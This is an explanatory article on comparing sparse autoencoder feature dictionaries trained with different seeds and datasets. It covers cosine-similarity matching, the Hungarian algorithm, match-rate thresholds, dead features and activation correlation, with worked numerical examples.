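# Measuring similarity between feature dictionaries learned on different datasets and random seeds

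## What a feature dictionary is and why two of them can differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few components at a time. These components are called features, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a neural network computes by examining its parts. A typical feature is active on something a person can name, such as Arabic script or citations in court documents. But two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model often end up with different dictionaries. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how different they are, and how much of the difference comes from the training text, the random starting point and the settings.

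### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the layer's activations. In a layer of 512 neurons, the list has 512 entries, so we can treat it as a vector in 512-dimensional space.

Reading that vector one neuron at a time works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons. Each property gets its own direction in the space (a particular mixture of neurons) rather than its own neuron. The directions overlap slightly,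 which does little harm as long as only a few properties are present on any one token.

If that is right, an activation vector $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The activation $f_i(x)$ is zero when the feature is absent from the input and larger the more strongly it is present. On a token inside a Base64 string (binary data written as text), the activation of a Base64 feature would be large and nearly all the others would be zero.

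Bricken and colleagues looked for between 512 and 131,072 such directions in a 512-dimensional layer. With more than 512 directions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a weighted sum, and most of them are uninformative. To get a useful answer, we also require sparsity, which means looking for sums that come close to $x$ with very few nonzero weights.

### The sparse autoencoder

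An SAE learns the directions and a rule for computing the weights at the same time. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the vector $x$, of length $n$, into $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is the width of the dictionary and is normally much larger than $n$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ and the feature's encoder vector, adds a bias and applies the function $\sigma$, which sets most of the outputs to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's decoder vector and sums the products to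 get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Strictly speaking, the dictionary is the set of $m$ decoder vectors.

In this literature, "feature" commonly means the learned unit just described. But some papers, including *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026), call that unit a latent and use "feature" for the property of the model that the unit may or may not capture.

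A feature's encoder and decoder vectors need not point the same way. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between them (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones). They can differ because the encoder vector has to detect its feature without responding to similar ones, while the decoder vector only has to approximate the feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues saw this in three features for different kinds of Base64 text, whose decoder vectors were closer in direction than their encoder vectors. Anyone comparing two dictionaries therefore has to choose which vectors to compare, or compare the activations instead.

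Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make a loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The two aims conflict because, at a fixed width, a sparser description is usually less accurate. Some versions add a term to revive "dead" features, which have stopped activating on any input.

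Three designs are common, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original design, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalizes the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm). This penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. In addition, making the encoder weights smaller and the decoder weights larger in proportion lowers the penalty without changing the output. The standard fix for this rescaling is to hold every decoder vector to length one.

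A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ sets the sparsity level exactly. Makhzani and Frey introduced the idea in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Leo Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A variant called BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others.

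The JumpReLU design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each feature its own learned threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is based on the number of active features. This number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary training could not adjust the thresholds. The design therefore uses an estimated slope close to each threshold.

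### Features have no natural order

Nothing in the equations cares which feature comes first. Take a trained SAE and swap features 5 and 812: exchange the two rows of the encoder matrix, the two encoder biases and the two columns of the decoder matrix. The same numbers now come out in different slots, each multiplies the same decoder vector as before, and the sum is the same. For a general reordering, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector. The shuffled SAE has weights

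$$W_{\text{enc}}' = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top}$$

Reordering the features with a permutation matrix $P$ gives activations $P f(x)$ and the reconstruction $W_{\text{dec}} P^{\top} P f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, this reconstruction equals $\hat{x}$ for every input. The loss is also unchanged, because all three sparsity rules apply to every feature in the same way (in a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds must be reordered along with their features). A dictionary of width $m$ therefore has $m!$ equivalent orderings.

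Training begins from random weights, so the index at which a feature ends up is arbitrary. Index 5 may hold a Base64 feature in one run and a percent-sign feature in the next, where the Base64 feature may have a different index or be missing. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a shuffled copy of a dictionary to test comparison methods. The copy contains the same features as the original, so a method that scores the pair below perfect agreement is measuring order as well as content. Comparing two dictionaries therefore has to start with matching their features.

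The decoder vectors of two SAEs trained on the same layer can be compared directly, because both SAEs describe the same space, with the same neurons as its axes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* when they move features from one SAE into another without transforming them. Decoder vectors from two separately trained language models can't be compared directly, because the models' neurons do not correspond. Bricken and colleagues compared features across two such models by looking at which tokens activated them.

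### What can differ between two runs

Fixing the layer and the network fixes how text becomes activations. The rest is up to whoever trains the SAE, beginning with the text.

The kind of text determines which activation vectors an SAE is trained on. An SAE trained on program code gets few examples of how the model processes poetry. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five different text distributions and found that any two shared only some of their features. Two runs on the same kind of text can still use different samples of it. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, took the activations at 250 tokens from each passage, and trained on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors. Another sample from the same passages would have been equally good but slightly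 different. The order of the data can also matter, because training proceeds in small batches and each step starts from where the last one ended. Changing the kind of text also changes the sample, which in turn changes the order.

Two dictionaries can also differ because their SAEs started from different initial weights, which the seed determines. The loss of an SAE is nonconvex, meaning that it has many separate low points where training can settle, and in an earlier version of their paper Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the disagreement they found between seeds to this. In their main experiment, nine SAEs of width 32,768, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. In other experiments, one seed may control both the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, so changing it changes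 both. A shared seed can also go unnoticed. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match its features between adjacent layers.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theorem on when such accidents should stop mattering. It shows that an SAE trained on a full set of activations and one trained on a random fraction of it approach the same features, up to their order, given enough data. The result depends heavily on two of its assumptions, that training reaches the lowest point of the loss and that all the lowest points share a single set of features. The first is doubtful for a nonconvex loss, and the second is close to what comparing dictionaries is meant to find out.

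The remaining differences are settings: width, sparsity level, architecture and length of training. Changing only the width or sparsity can change the features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents objects in three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe each object with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature per combination, such as "blue square". Both describe every object, but the sparsity penalty favors the second because it needs only one active feature per object. In real dictionaries, the best-known effect of width is feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. When Bricken and colleagues increased the width from 512 features to 4,096, a single Base64 feature became three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary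 text.

Architecture is hard to vary on its own. TopK fixes the sparsity level exactly, but in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs sparsity depends indirectly on $\lambda$, so SAEs with different architectures can easily differ in sparsity too. Longer training usually means more data, unless the run repeats its data. It also changes which features remain. Bricken and colleagues found that additional steps eliminated more of the features that almost never activate.

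### Two views of what a dictionary is

Bricken and colleagues asked, without taking a side, whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Much of the interest in comparing dictionaries comes from this question, because the two answers lead to different expectations about which features separate runs should produce.

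One view is that a network has a set of true features and that a good enough SAE would list them. This appeals to people working on AI safety because a complete list might let someone verify that a model will never lie. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features that training would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily wide, and that narrower dictionaries return less specific versions of it. Leask and colleagues call units "canonical" if they are unique, complete and atomic (they do not break down into smaller units). Of these properties, uniqueness is the one that separate runs can test. If there is one correct list and SAEs find it, two seeds should produce the same features in a different order. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize this kind of consistency and measure it routinely.

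Peng and colleagues formalized the first view. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features. Any dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly with the same width and sparsity must then contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. A dictionary with fewer features would need at least twice as many active on some input. The theorem does not apply to the colors and shapes, because no object is both red and blue. Real SAEs are probably much narrower than the full set, and Peng and colleagues argue that these SAEs recover the features most prevalent in their training text. So on this view, two dictionaries trained on different texts need only share the features that are prevalent in both texts.

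The other view is that a dictionary is one useful way, among other possible ones, to divide up the activation space. Paulo and Belrose describe the categories as divisible into further categories, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two claims. The weak claim is that networks represent many features as directions, and Smith considers it well supported. The strong claim is that such directions account for everything, or nearly everything, that a network represents, which no number of examples of the weak claim can establish. Someone who holds only the weak claim has no particular reason to expect two runs to agree, and can use either dictionary if it reconstructs the activations well and helps with the task.

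Even if two dictionaries agree, their features could still be artifacts of the training method. Bricken and colleagues took recurring features as evidence that they had found more than artifacts, but acknowledged that a method could produce the same artifacts consistently.

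## Comparing feature directions: maximum cosine similarity and one-to-one matching

Two SAEs trained on the same layer have decoder vectors in the same activation space, so we can compare their dictionaries from their weights alone. The usual method is to normalize the decoder vectors, compute the cosine similarity between every vector in one dictionary and every vector in the other, pair up the features, and then either average the similarities of the pairs or count how many pass a threshold. Researchers differ in how they pair features and how they turn the similarities into a score, and these choices can make the same two dictionaries look much more or less alike.

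### From two decoders to a table of similarities

Call the dictionaries A and B, and their widths $m_A$ and $m_B$. Normalizing means dividing each decoder vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. The length carries no information of its own, since it can be traded off against the size of the activations. The cosine similarity of feature $i$ in A and feature $j$ in B is the dot product of their normalized vectors:

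$$C_{ij} = \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_j^B}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert \, \lVert d_j^B \rVert}$$

These numbers form a matrix $C$ with $m_A$ rows and $m_B$ columns. For two dictionaries of width 32,768, it has more than a billion entries. Here is an invented example with three features in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

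A1 and A2 both point in almost the same direction as B1. A3 is fairly close to B3, and B2 has no close counterpart in A. A1 is 18 degrees from B1 and A2 is 26 degrees from it, so A1 and A2 are at most 44 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.72. They might be two narrow features where B has one broad feature, or near-copies of a single feature. Either way, we have to decide whether B1 can be matched to both.

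### Mean maximum cosine similarity

One answer is yes. We pair each feature of A with its nearest neighbor in B, whether or not that neighbor already has a partner, and average the similarities. This is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m_A} \sum_{i=1}^{m_A} \max_j C_{ij}$$

In the example, the largest entries of the three rows are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, so the MMCS from A to B is 0.87. From B to A, we average the largest entry of each column instead. These are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75, which gives 0.70. The score is lower in this direction because it includes B2, which has no close match in A.

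The measure goes back to December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used it in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They first used it on artificial activations, which they made by adding up a few known directions at a time. They trained an SAE on these activations and measured how close the nearest learned feature came to each true direction. Matching only from true features to learned ones makes sense here, because the goal is to check whether each true feature appears somewhere in the dictionary, and extra learned features do no harm. The score declined only slowly as they increased the dictionary's width to eight times the number of true features.

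They then applied the same formula to pairs of learned dictionaries, neither of which was known to be correct. They reasoned that two dictionaries that both found the true features must agree, while two that did not would probably contain different errors. When the widths differed, they averaged over the features of the smaller dictionary. If both dictionaries have exactly as many features as the data, the score should reach its maximum. If the smaller one has too few, it must omit or merge some true features, which lowers the score. If only the larger one has too many, the score should hardly change, because its surplus features will rarely be the nearest neighbor of any feature in the smaller one. If both have too many, the smaller one's surplus features enter the average and lower it somewhat.

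A peak in the score should therefore mark the right width. This worked on the artificial data, but on a small language model the peak was much less clear, and dictionaries of different widths often contained quite different features. The Conjecture team also pointed out that a dictionary can contain several copies of one true feature without affecting the score, which is a weakness of the measure.

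### One-to-one matching

The alternative is to allow each feature at most one partner. Two dictionaries of width $m$ can be paired off in $m!$ ways, and we want the pairing with the highest total similarity. Giving each feature in turn the best partner still available can produce a much lower total. Suppose that feature A1 has similarities of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.80 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.50. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives an average of 0.80.

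The Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. It solves the general problem of assigning items in one set to items in another, such as workers to jobs, at the lowest total cost. In our three-by-three example, it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average similarity of (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.70. The best pairing that matches A2 with B1 averages 0.65.

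The one-to-one average of 0.70 equals the MMCS from B to A because B1, B2 and B3 have different nearest neighbors (A1, A2 and A3), so pairing each with its nearest neighbor already gives a one-to-one matching. In general, for dictionaries of equal width, the one-to-one average cannot exceed the MMCS in either direction, because no feature's assigned partner can be closer than its nearest neighbor.

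Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian algorithm because it gives the right answer for a shuffled copy of a dictionary and does not map many features to one. Only the second property distinguishes it from MMCS, since MMCS also gives a shuffled copy a perfect score and only methods that compare features by index fail that test.

A widely applicable score of this kind is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which Song and colleagues proposed in their 2025 position paper. The conference version, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, derives it from a more general measure:

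$$\text{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |C_{ij}|, \qquad n = \min(m_A, m_B)$$

Here $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings with $n$ pairs. PW-MCC is the case where A and B are two learned dictionaries of the same width. In our example, PW-MCC is 0.70. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average it over all pairs of runs. The word "correlation" in the name comes from earlier work on separating mixed signals, but PW-MCC compares the features' directions and does not use their activations.

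Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent if one becomes the other when we reorder its decoder vectors and multiply each by some nonzero number. In the formula, the matching removes the effect of order, cosine similarity removes the effect of length, and the absolute value removes the effect of negative multipliers, which reverse a vector's direction.

One-to-one matching takes much more computation than finding nearest neighbors, which needs only a single pass through the matrix. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width makes it take about eight times as long. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of width 65,536. Partly to save computation, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the maximum rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained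 96 SAEs with different seeds and compared each feature of one SAE with all the features of the other 95. They also wanted to know how often each feature reappears, which only requires checking whether it has a close neighbor in each of the other dictionaries.

### Counting matches above a threshold

Very different sets of matches can have the same average similarity. An average of 0.70 might mean that every feature has a moderately similar partner, or that 60 percent have a perfect one and the rest have partners at 0.25. Many papers therefore report a match rate, the share of features whose similarity to their partner exceeds a threshold.

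The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7. Peng and colleagues take it from Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues take it from Leask and colleagues. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which about half of a vector's squared length lies along the other vector and the rest is perpendicular to it. Unrelated vectors rarely come that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but 0.7 is still a loose standard for calling two features the same. Two features that each have a similarity of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, and the maximum rule would still count both as matched to it.

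Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by varying it for several types of SAE. Raising the threshold necessarily reduced the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run, but the ranking of the SAE types stayed the same. A match rate therefore means little unless its threshold is given, but comparing match rates at the same threshold is more robust.

Counting also makes new pairing rules possible. Peng and colleagues link two features whenever their similarity reaches the threshold, regardless of how far above it they are. They then count the links in a maximum-cardinality matching, which is the largest set of links in which no feature appears twice. (They call it a maximum matching, which is different from the maximum rule behind MMCS.) This count suits their purposes because their theory predicts a minimum number of features that two dictionaries must share.

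Running the Hungarian algorithm and then applying the threshold can count fewer matches than finding a maximum-cardinality matching among the pairs that pass the threshold. For example, if two features of A have similarities (0.95, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.50) to two features of B, the Hungarian algorithm pairs them at 0.95 and 0.50 because that total is higher, and only one pair passes a threshold of 0.7. The maximum-cardinality matching pairs them at 0.71 and 0.71, and both pass.

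Peng and colleagues also use a stricter rule, exclusive matching. It keeps a link only if neither of its two features has any other link. If B1 is close to both A1 and A2, exclusive matching counts neither pair, since there is no clear answer as to which one is the match. Here is what each rule gives for the three-by-three example at a threshold of 0.7:

| Rule | Pairs it accepts | Count |
|---|---|---|
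| Maximum, from A to B | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 3 |
| Maximum, from B to A | B1–A1, B3–A3 | 2 |
| Hungarian, then threshold | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 2 |
| Maximum-cardinality | A3–B3 and either A1–B1 or A2–B1 | 2 |
| Exclusive | A3–B3 | 1 |

The match rate for A is thus 100, 67 or 33 percent, depending on the rule. The maximum rule always gives at least as many matches as maximum-cardinality matching, which always gives at least as many as exclusive matching.

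### Does MMCS double-count?

A comparison of training methods led to a dispute over whether several features should be able to share a partner. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SAEs with "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the language model's output rather than the activations of one layer. Measured by maximum cosine similarity, two ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, while two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. A third type, trained to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers, also learned similar features across seeds.

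A reader who tried to reproduce some of these plots objected that the measure double-counts. If four features of one dictionary surround a single feature of the other, all four get a high score from that feature, but in the other direction it contributes only one high score. In an extreme one-dimensional case, A contains two features that both point right, and B contains one that points right and one that points left. Every feature of A has a perfect match in B, so the MMCS from A to B is 1. From B to A, the two maximum similarities are 1 and −1, so the MMCS is 0.

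One of the paper's authors agreed that a feature could be the nearest neighbor of several others, but did not think it obvious that a single summary of similarity should rule this out. The paper's conclusions did not depend on the answer, since the reader got the same qualitative result when applying the Hungarian algorithm to 10,000 features from an ordinary and an end-to-end SAE. The reader later confirmed that end-to-end SAEs vary more between seeds.

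I think the disagreement largely goes away once we say what we want to measure.

MMCS from A to B is the right score for testing whether B contains something close to each feature of A, since it doesn't matter then if several features of A share the same closest match in B. Testing whether A and B contain the same features requires a one-to-one matching, because only that guarantees a lower score when one dictionary uses two features where the other uses one.

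Averaging the MMCS over both directions helps with the one-dimensional example but doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose A has two copies of a feature $x$ and one of a feature $y$, perpendicular to $x$, while B has one copy of $x$ and two of $y$. Every feature in either dictionary has a perfect match in the other, so the MMCS is 1 in both directions. A one-to-one matching has to pair the spare $x$ with the spare $y$, so its average cosine similarity is 0.67.

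### How much the pairing rule matters in practice

For SAEs of the same width that differ only in their seed, the choice between nearest-neighbor and Hungarian matching usually makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of features were as similar to their Hungarian partner as to their nearest neighbor, and the share of features with similarity above 0.7 was essentially the same under both rules. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with Hungarian matching, 97.8 percent of the features matched by at least one rule were matched by both.

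Peng and colleagues found the same for SAEs trained on different datasets. Across pairs of datasets, 26 to 59 percent of features had a partner under maximum-cardinality matching, and 25 to 57 percent under exclusive matching. If many features had had two or more neighbors above 0.7, exclusive matching would have excluded them and the gap between the two methods would have been much larger. Cases like A1, A2 and B1 therefore seem to be rare in these dictionaries.

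The choice of matching rule matters more when the dictionaries differ in width. A dictionary of width 4,096 can supply one-to-one partners for at most 12.5 percent of a dictionary of width 32,768, however similar their features are. The maximum rule has no such limit, so if the wider dictionary splits each broad feature into eight narrow ones that all stay within 46 degrees of it, every feature of the wider dictionary counts as matched. A match rate between dictionaries of different widths should therefore specify which dictionary's features it is a share of. The share of the smaller dictionary is usually more informative.

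Surplus width can lower the matching score even when the two dictionaries are equally wide. Song and colleagues trained SAEs of width 160 on artificial data with only 80 true features. The dictionaries scored 0.95 when matched against the true features but only 0.77 when matched against each other. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can match one true feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. The formula also contributes to the gap. The comparison with the true features pairs each of them with its best match and ignores the other 80 learned features, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

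Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report the biggest discrepancy between rules in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and scored them by both rules. By the maximum rule, 48.28 percent of features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a feature in an SAE trained with another seed. By the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose, which requires one-to-one matchings of the encoder vectors and of the decoder vectors to agree, the figure was 1.74 percent. Since the stricter rule adds two requirements at once, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from one-to-one matching and how much from comparing encoder vectors as well.

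The choice of rule also affected which training method looked better. Jedryszek and Crook trained some SAEs with a penalty on large weights. The penalty lowered the share of matches under the maximum rule from 48.28 to 42.88 percent, and the MMCS from 0.48 to 0.39, but it raised the share under the strict rule from 1.74 to 12.54 percent. So the agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between the rules doesn't hold for all SAEs, and it's worth checking again for a new type of SAE or kind of data.

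### Signed or absolute similarity

PW-MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so two vectors that point in opposite directions count as a perfect match. Jedryszek and Crook do the same. Gerasimov and colleagues use the signed value. Peng and colleagues also use the signed value for SAE features, and take absolute values only for the principal components they compute as a baseline. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because reversing both the vector and its coefficients leaves their product unchanged.

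The same argument works for an SAE feature only if its activation can be negative. In a ReLU SAE it can't, so a feature that adds a vector $d$ can't replace one that adds $-d$. If a model represented warm and cold weather as opposite directions, an SAE might learn one feature for each, and they would activate on different texts. Absolute cosine similarity would treat them as the same feature, so signed cosine similarity is the better choice for ReLU SAEs.

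A feature with a close partner pointing the same way gets the same score whether similarities are signed or absolute. Taking the absolute value mainly affects features without such a partner, because their strongest similarity may be negative. It can only raise scores, so averages of absolute and signed similarities are not directly comparable.

### Features that never activate

A dead feature contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so its decoder vector can point anywhere. Dead features included in a comparison between seeds will mostly lack matches and lower the score. Braun and colleagues count a feature as dead if it does not activate on a set of 500,000 tokens. One of their ordinary SAEs began with 46,080 features and had about 26,000 alive after training. Even if every living feature had a perfect match in another run, the match rate over the whole dictionary could be as low as 56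 percent. Between two runs with the same seed, dead features might instead raise the score, since both copies could still be close to the same starting vector.

Excluding dead features requires defining them, and definitions vary. Jedryszek and Crook call a feature alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. This test uses only the weights, but it can exclude a feature that does activate.

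Excluding dead features also changes the total from which a percentage is calculated. Jedryszek and Crook applied a weight penalty to a TopK SAE on the small language model Pythia-70M, which left 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. They report that about 35 percent of living features were shared between seeds, compared with under 2 percent without the penalty. 35 percent of 1,699 is about 600 features, and 2 percent of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared features may have only about doubled while the percentage rose more than tenfold. Reporting the count next to the percentage avoids this ambiguity.

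Features that activate very rarely cause a milder version of the same problem. Song and colleagues found that these features tend to match poorly between runs, and that ReLU SAEs have many of them, which lowers the overall PW-MCC. They therefore break the score down by how often features activate.

### Encoder or decoder vectors

All of these measures also work for encoder vectors if we compute $C$ from the rows of the encoder matrices instead of the columns of the decoder matrices. Comparing decoders tests whether two features write the same thing, while comparing encoders tests whether they detect the same thing. Most of the measures above use the decoder.

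Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They call a feature shared only if both runs match it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In their SAEs, the encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. When the two runs chose different partners, the similarity was usually low in both, so most of those features would have failed the threshold anyway.

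Two SAEs can have similar encoder vectors even when their decoder vectors differ. The reader who questioned Braun and colleagues' MMCS scores suspected that this might be true of end-to-end SAEs. Many different decoder vectors might have the same effect on the language model's output, so two runs could detect the same properties but write them with different vectors. But the encoder vectors turned out to differ between seeds too.

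Two features with identical encoder vectors can still activate on different inputs, because their biases can differ. A feature with a high bias might respond to any mention of a court, while one with the same encoder vector but a low bias might respond only to the clearest legal citations. In a TopK SAE, activation also depends on the other features, because only the $k$ largest pre-activations are kept. Cosine similarity ignores both the bias and the other features, so checking whether two features respond to the same text requires running text through both SAEs.

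## Comparing feature activations on shared inputs

We can run the same text through two SAEs and record where each feature activates and how strongly. Two features with matching records detect the same thing in that text, even if their weights differ. Comparing records takes more computation than comparing weights, and the result depends on the text.

### Activation correlation

Suppose that a feature of dictionary A has activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ on $N$ inputs, and a feature of dictionary B has activations $b_1, \dots, b_N$ on the same inputs. Their activation correlation is the Pearson correlation

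$$\text{corr}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})(b_n - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n - \bar{b})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the features' average activations. The score is 1 if one feature's activation is always the same positive multiple of the other's, so it ignores overall scale. Two rarely active features can't get a strongly negative score. At worst they never activate together, which puts the score just below 0.

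To compare two dictionaries, we choose a set of inputs, run them through the network up to the layer in question, and pass the resulting vectors to both SAEs. We record every feature's activation on every input after applying the sparsity rule, so most entries are zero. We keep the zeros because an input that activates only one feature of a pair is evidence against a match. We then correlate every feature of A with every feature of B, which gives a matrix like the one for cosine similarities, and apply the same pairing rules.

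BatchTopK SAEs need an extra step because whether a feature is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold for each feature, chosen so that the feature activates about as often as before.

Bricken and colleagues brought activation correlation to SAE dictionaries in 2023 to compare features from two separately trained language models. They recorded activations on 40,960,000 tokens and matched each feature to the most correlated feature in the other model's dictionary. A feature that responds to Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 with its match. The median over all features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons.

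Feature activations can be compared even when the two models' activation spaces differ in size. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The vectors have 3,072 entries in one model and 4,096 in the other, so cosine similarity between decoder vectors from the two dictionaries is undefined. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in one model's dictionary had an activation correlation above 0.7 with a feature in the other's.

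### A few inputs decide the score

Many features are active on a tiny share of tokens. Suppose two features are each active on 10 of 10,000 tokens, always with an activation of 1. If they share 8 of those tokens, their correlation is 0.80. If they share 7, it is just under 0.70, so whether the pair passes the usual threshold can depend on a single token.

Tokens on which both features are inactive contribute almost nothing to the score, which is an advantage over counting how often the features agree. Two features that are each active on 10 of 10,000 tokens, with no overlap, still agree on 99.8 percent of the text because both are nearly always inactive.

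Strong activations affect the correlation more than weak ones. If two features each have an activation of 10 on one shared token and an activation of 1 on nine tokens that they don't share, their correlation is 0.92, although 18 of the 19 tokens activate only one of them. This weighting is often reasonable, since weak activations tend to be less specific. Only 25 percent of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature were in Arabic script, compared with 98 percent of those with activations above 5. But a high correlation can depend on very few inputs, so comparing rare features requires a lot of text. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would activate only about 41 times in the sample that Bricken and colleagues used.

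### Choosing the evaluation text

A held-out sample of the training data is the natural input for comparing two SAEs trained on the same dataset, but any choice of inputs biases the comparison when the SAEs were trained on different datasets.

Suppose dictionary A was learned on program code and has a feature for the programming language Python. Dictionary B was learned on a mixture of code and prose, and one of its features responds to both the language and the snake. On code, the two features could have a correlation of 1. Adding prose to the shared inputs can lower the correlation even though the features stay the same. It drops to 0.71 if the prose has as many mentions of the snake as the code has of the language, and to 0.50 if it has three times as many.

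If the inputs are all prose, A's feature never activates, so the correlation formula divides zero by zero and the correlation is undefined. We therefore can't tell from these inputs whether B has an equivalent feature, but a match rate over the whole dictionary still counts the feature as unmatched.

Peng and colleagues deal with this by evaluating each pair of SAEs on both training distributions. They trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five mixtures of text, including one of datasets that draw on Wikipedia and one of datasets that don't. Their results form a table with a row and a column for each mixture. Each entry compares the SAEs trained on the row's and column's mixtures, with both run on the row's mixture. Swapping the row and column changes the text the two SAEs run on, so the table need not be symmetric. The match rates ranged from 22 to 61 percent, close to the range for directions.

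These percentages are shares of all 16,384 features, including any that never activate on the given text. A low percentage can therefore mean that the dictionaries contain different features, that many of their features are inactive on that text, or both. Reporting the number of inactive features separately would help distinguish these cases.

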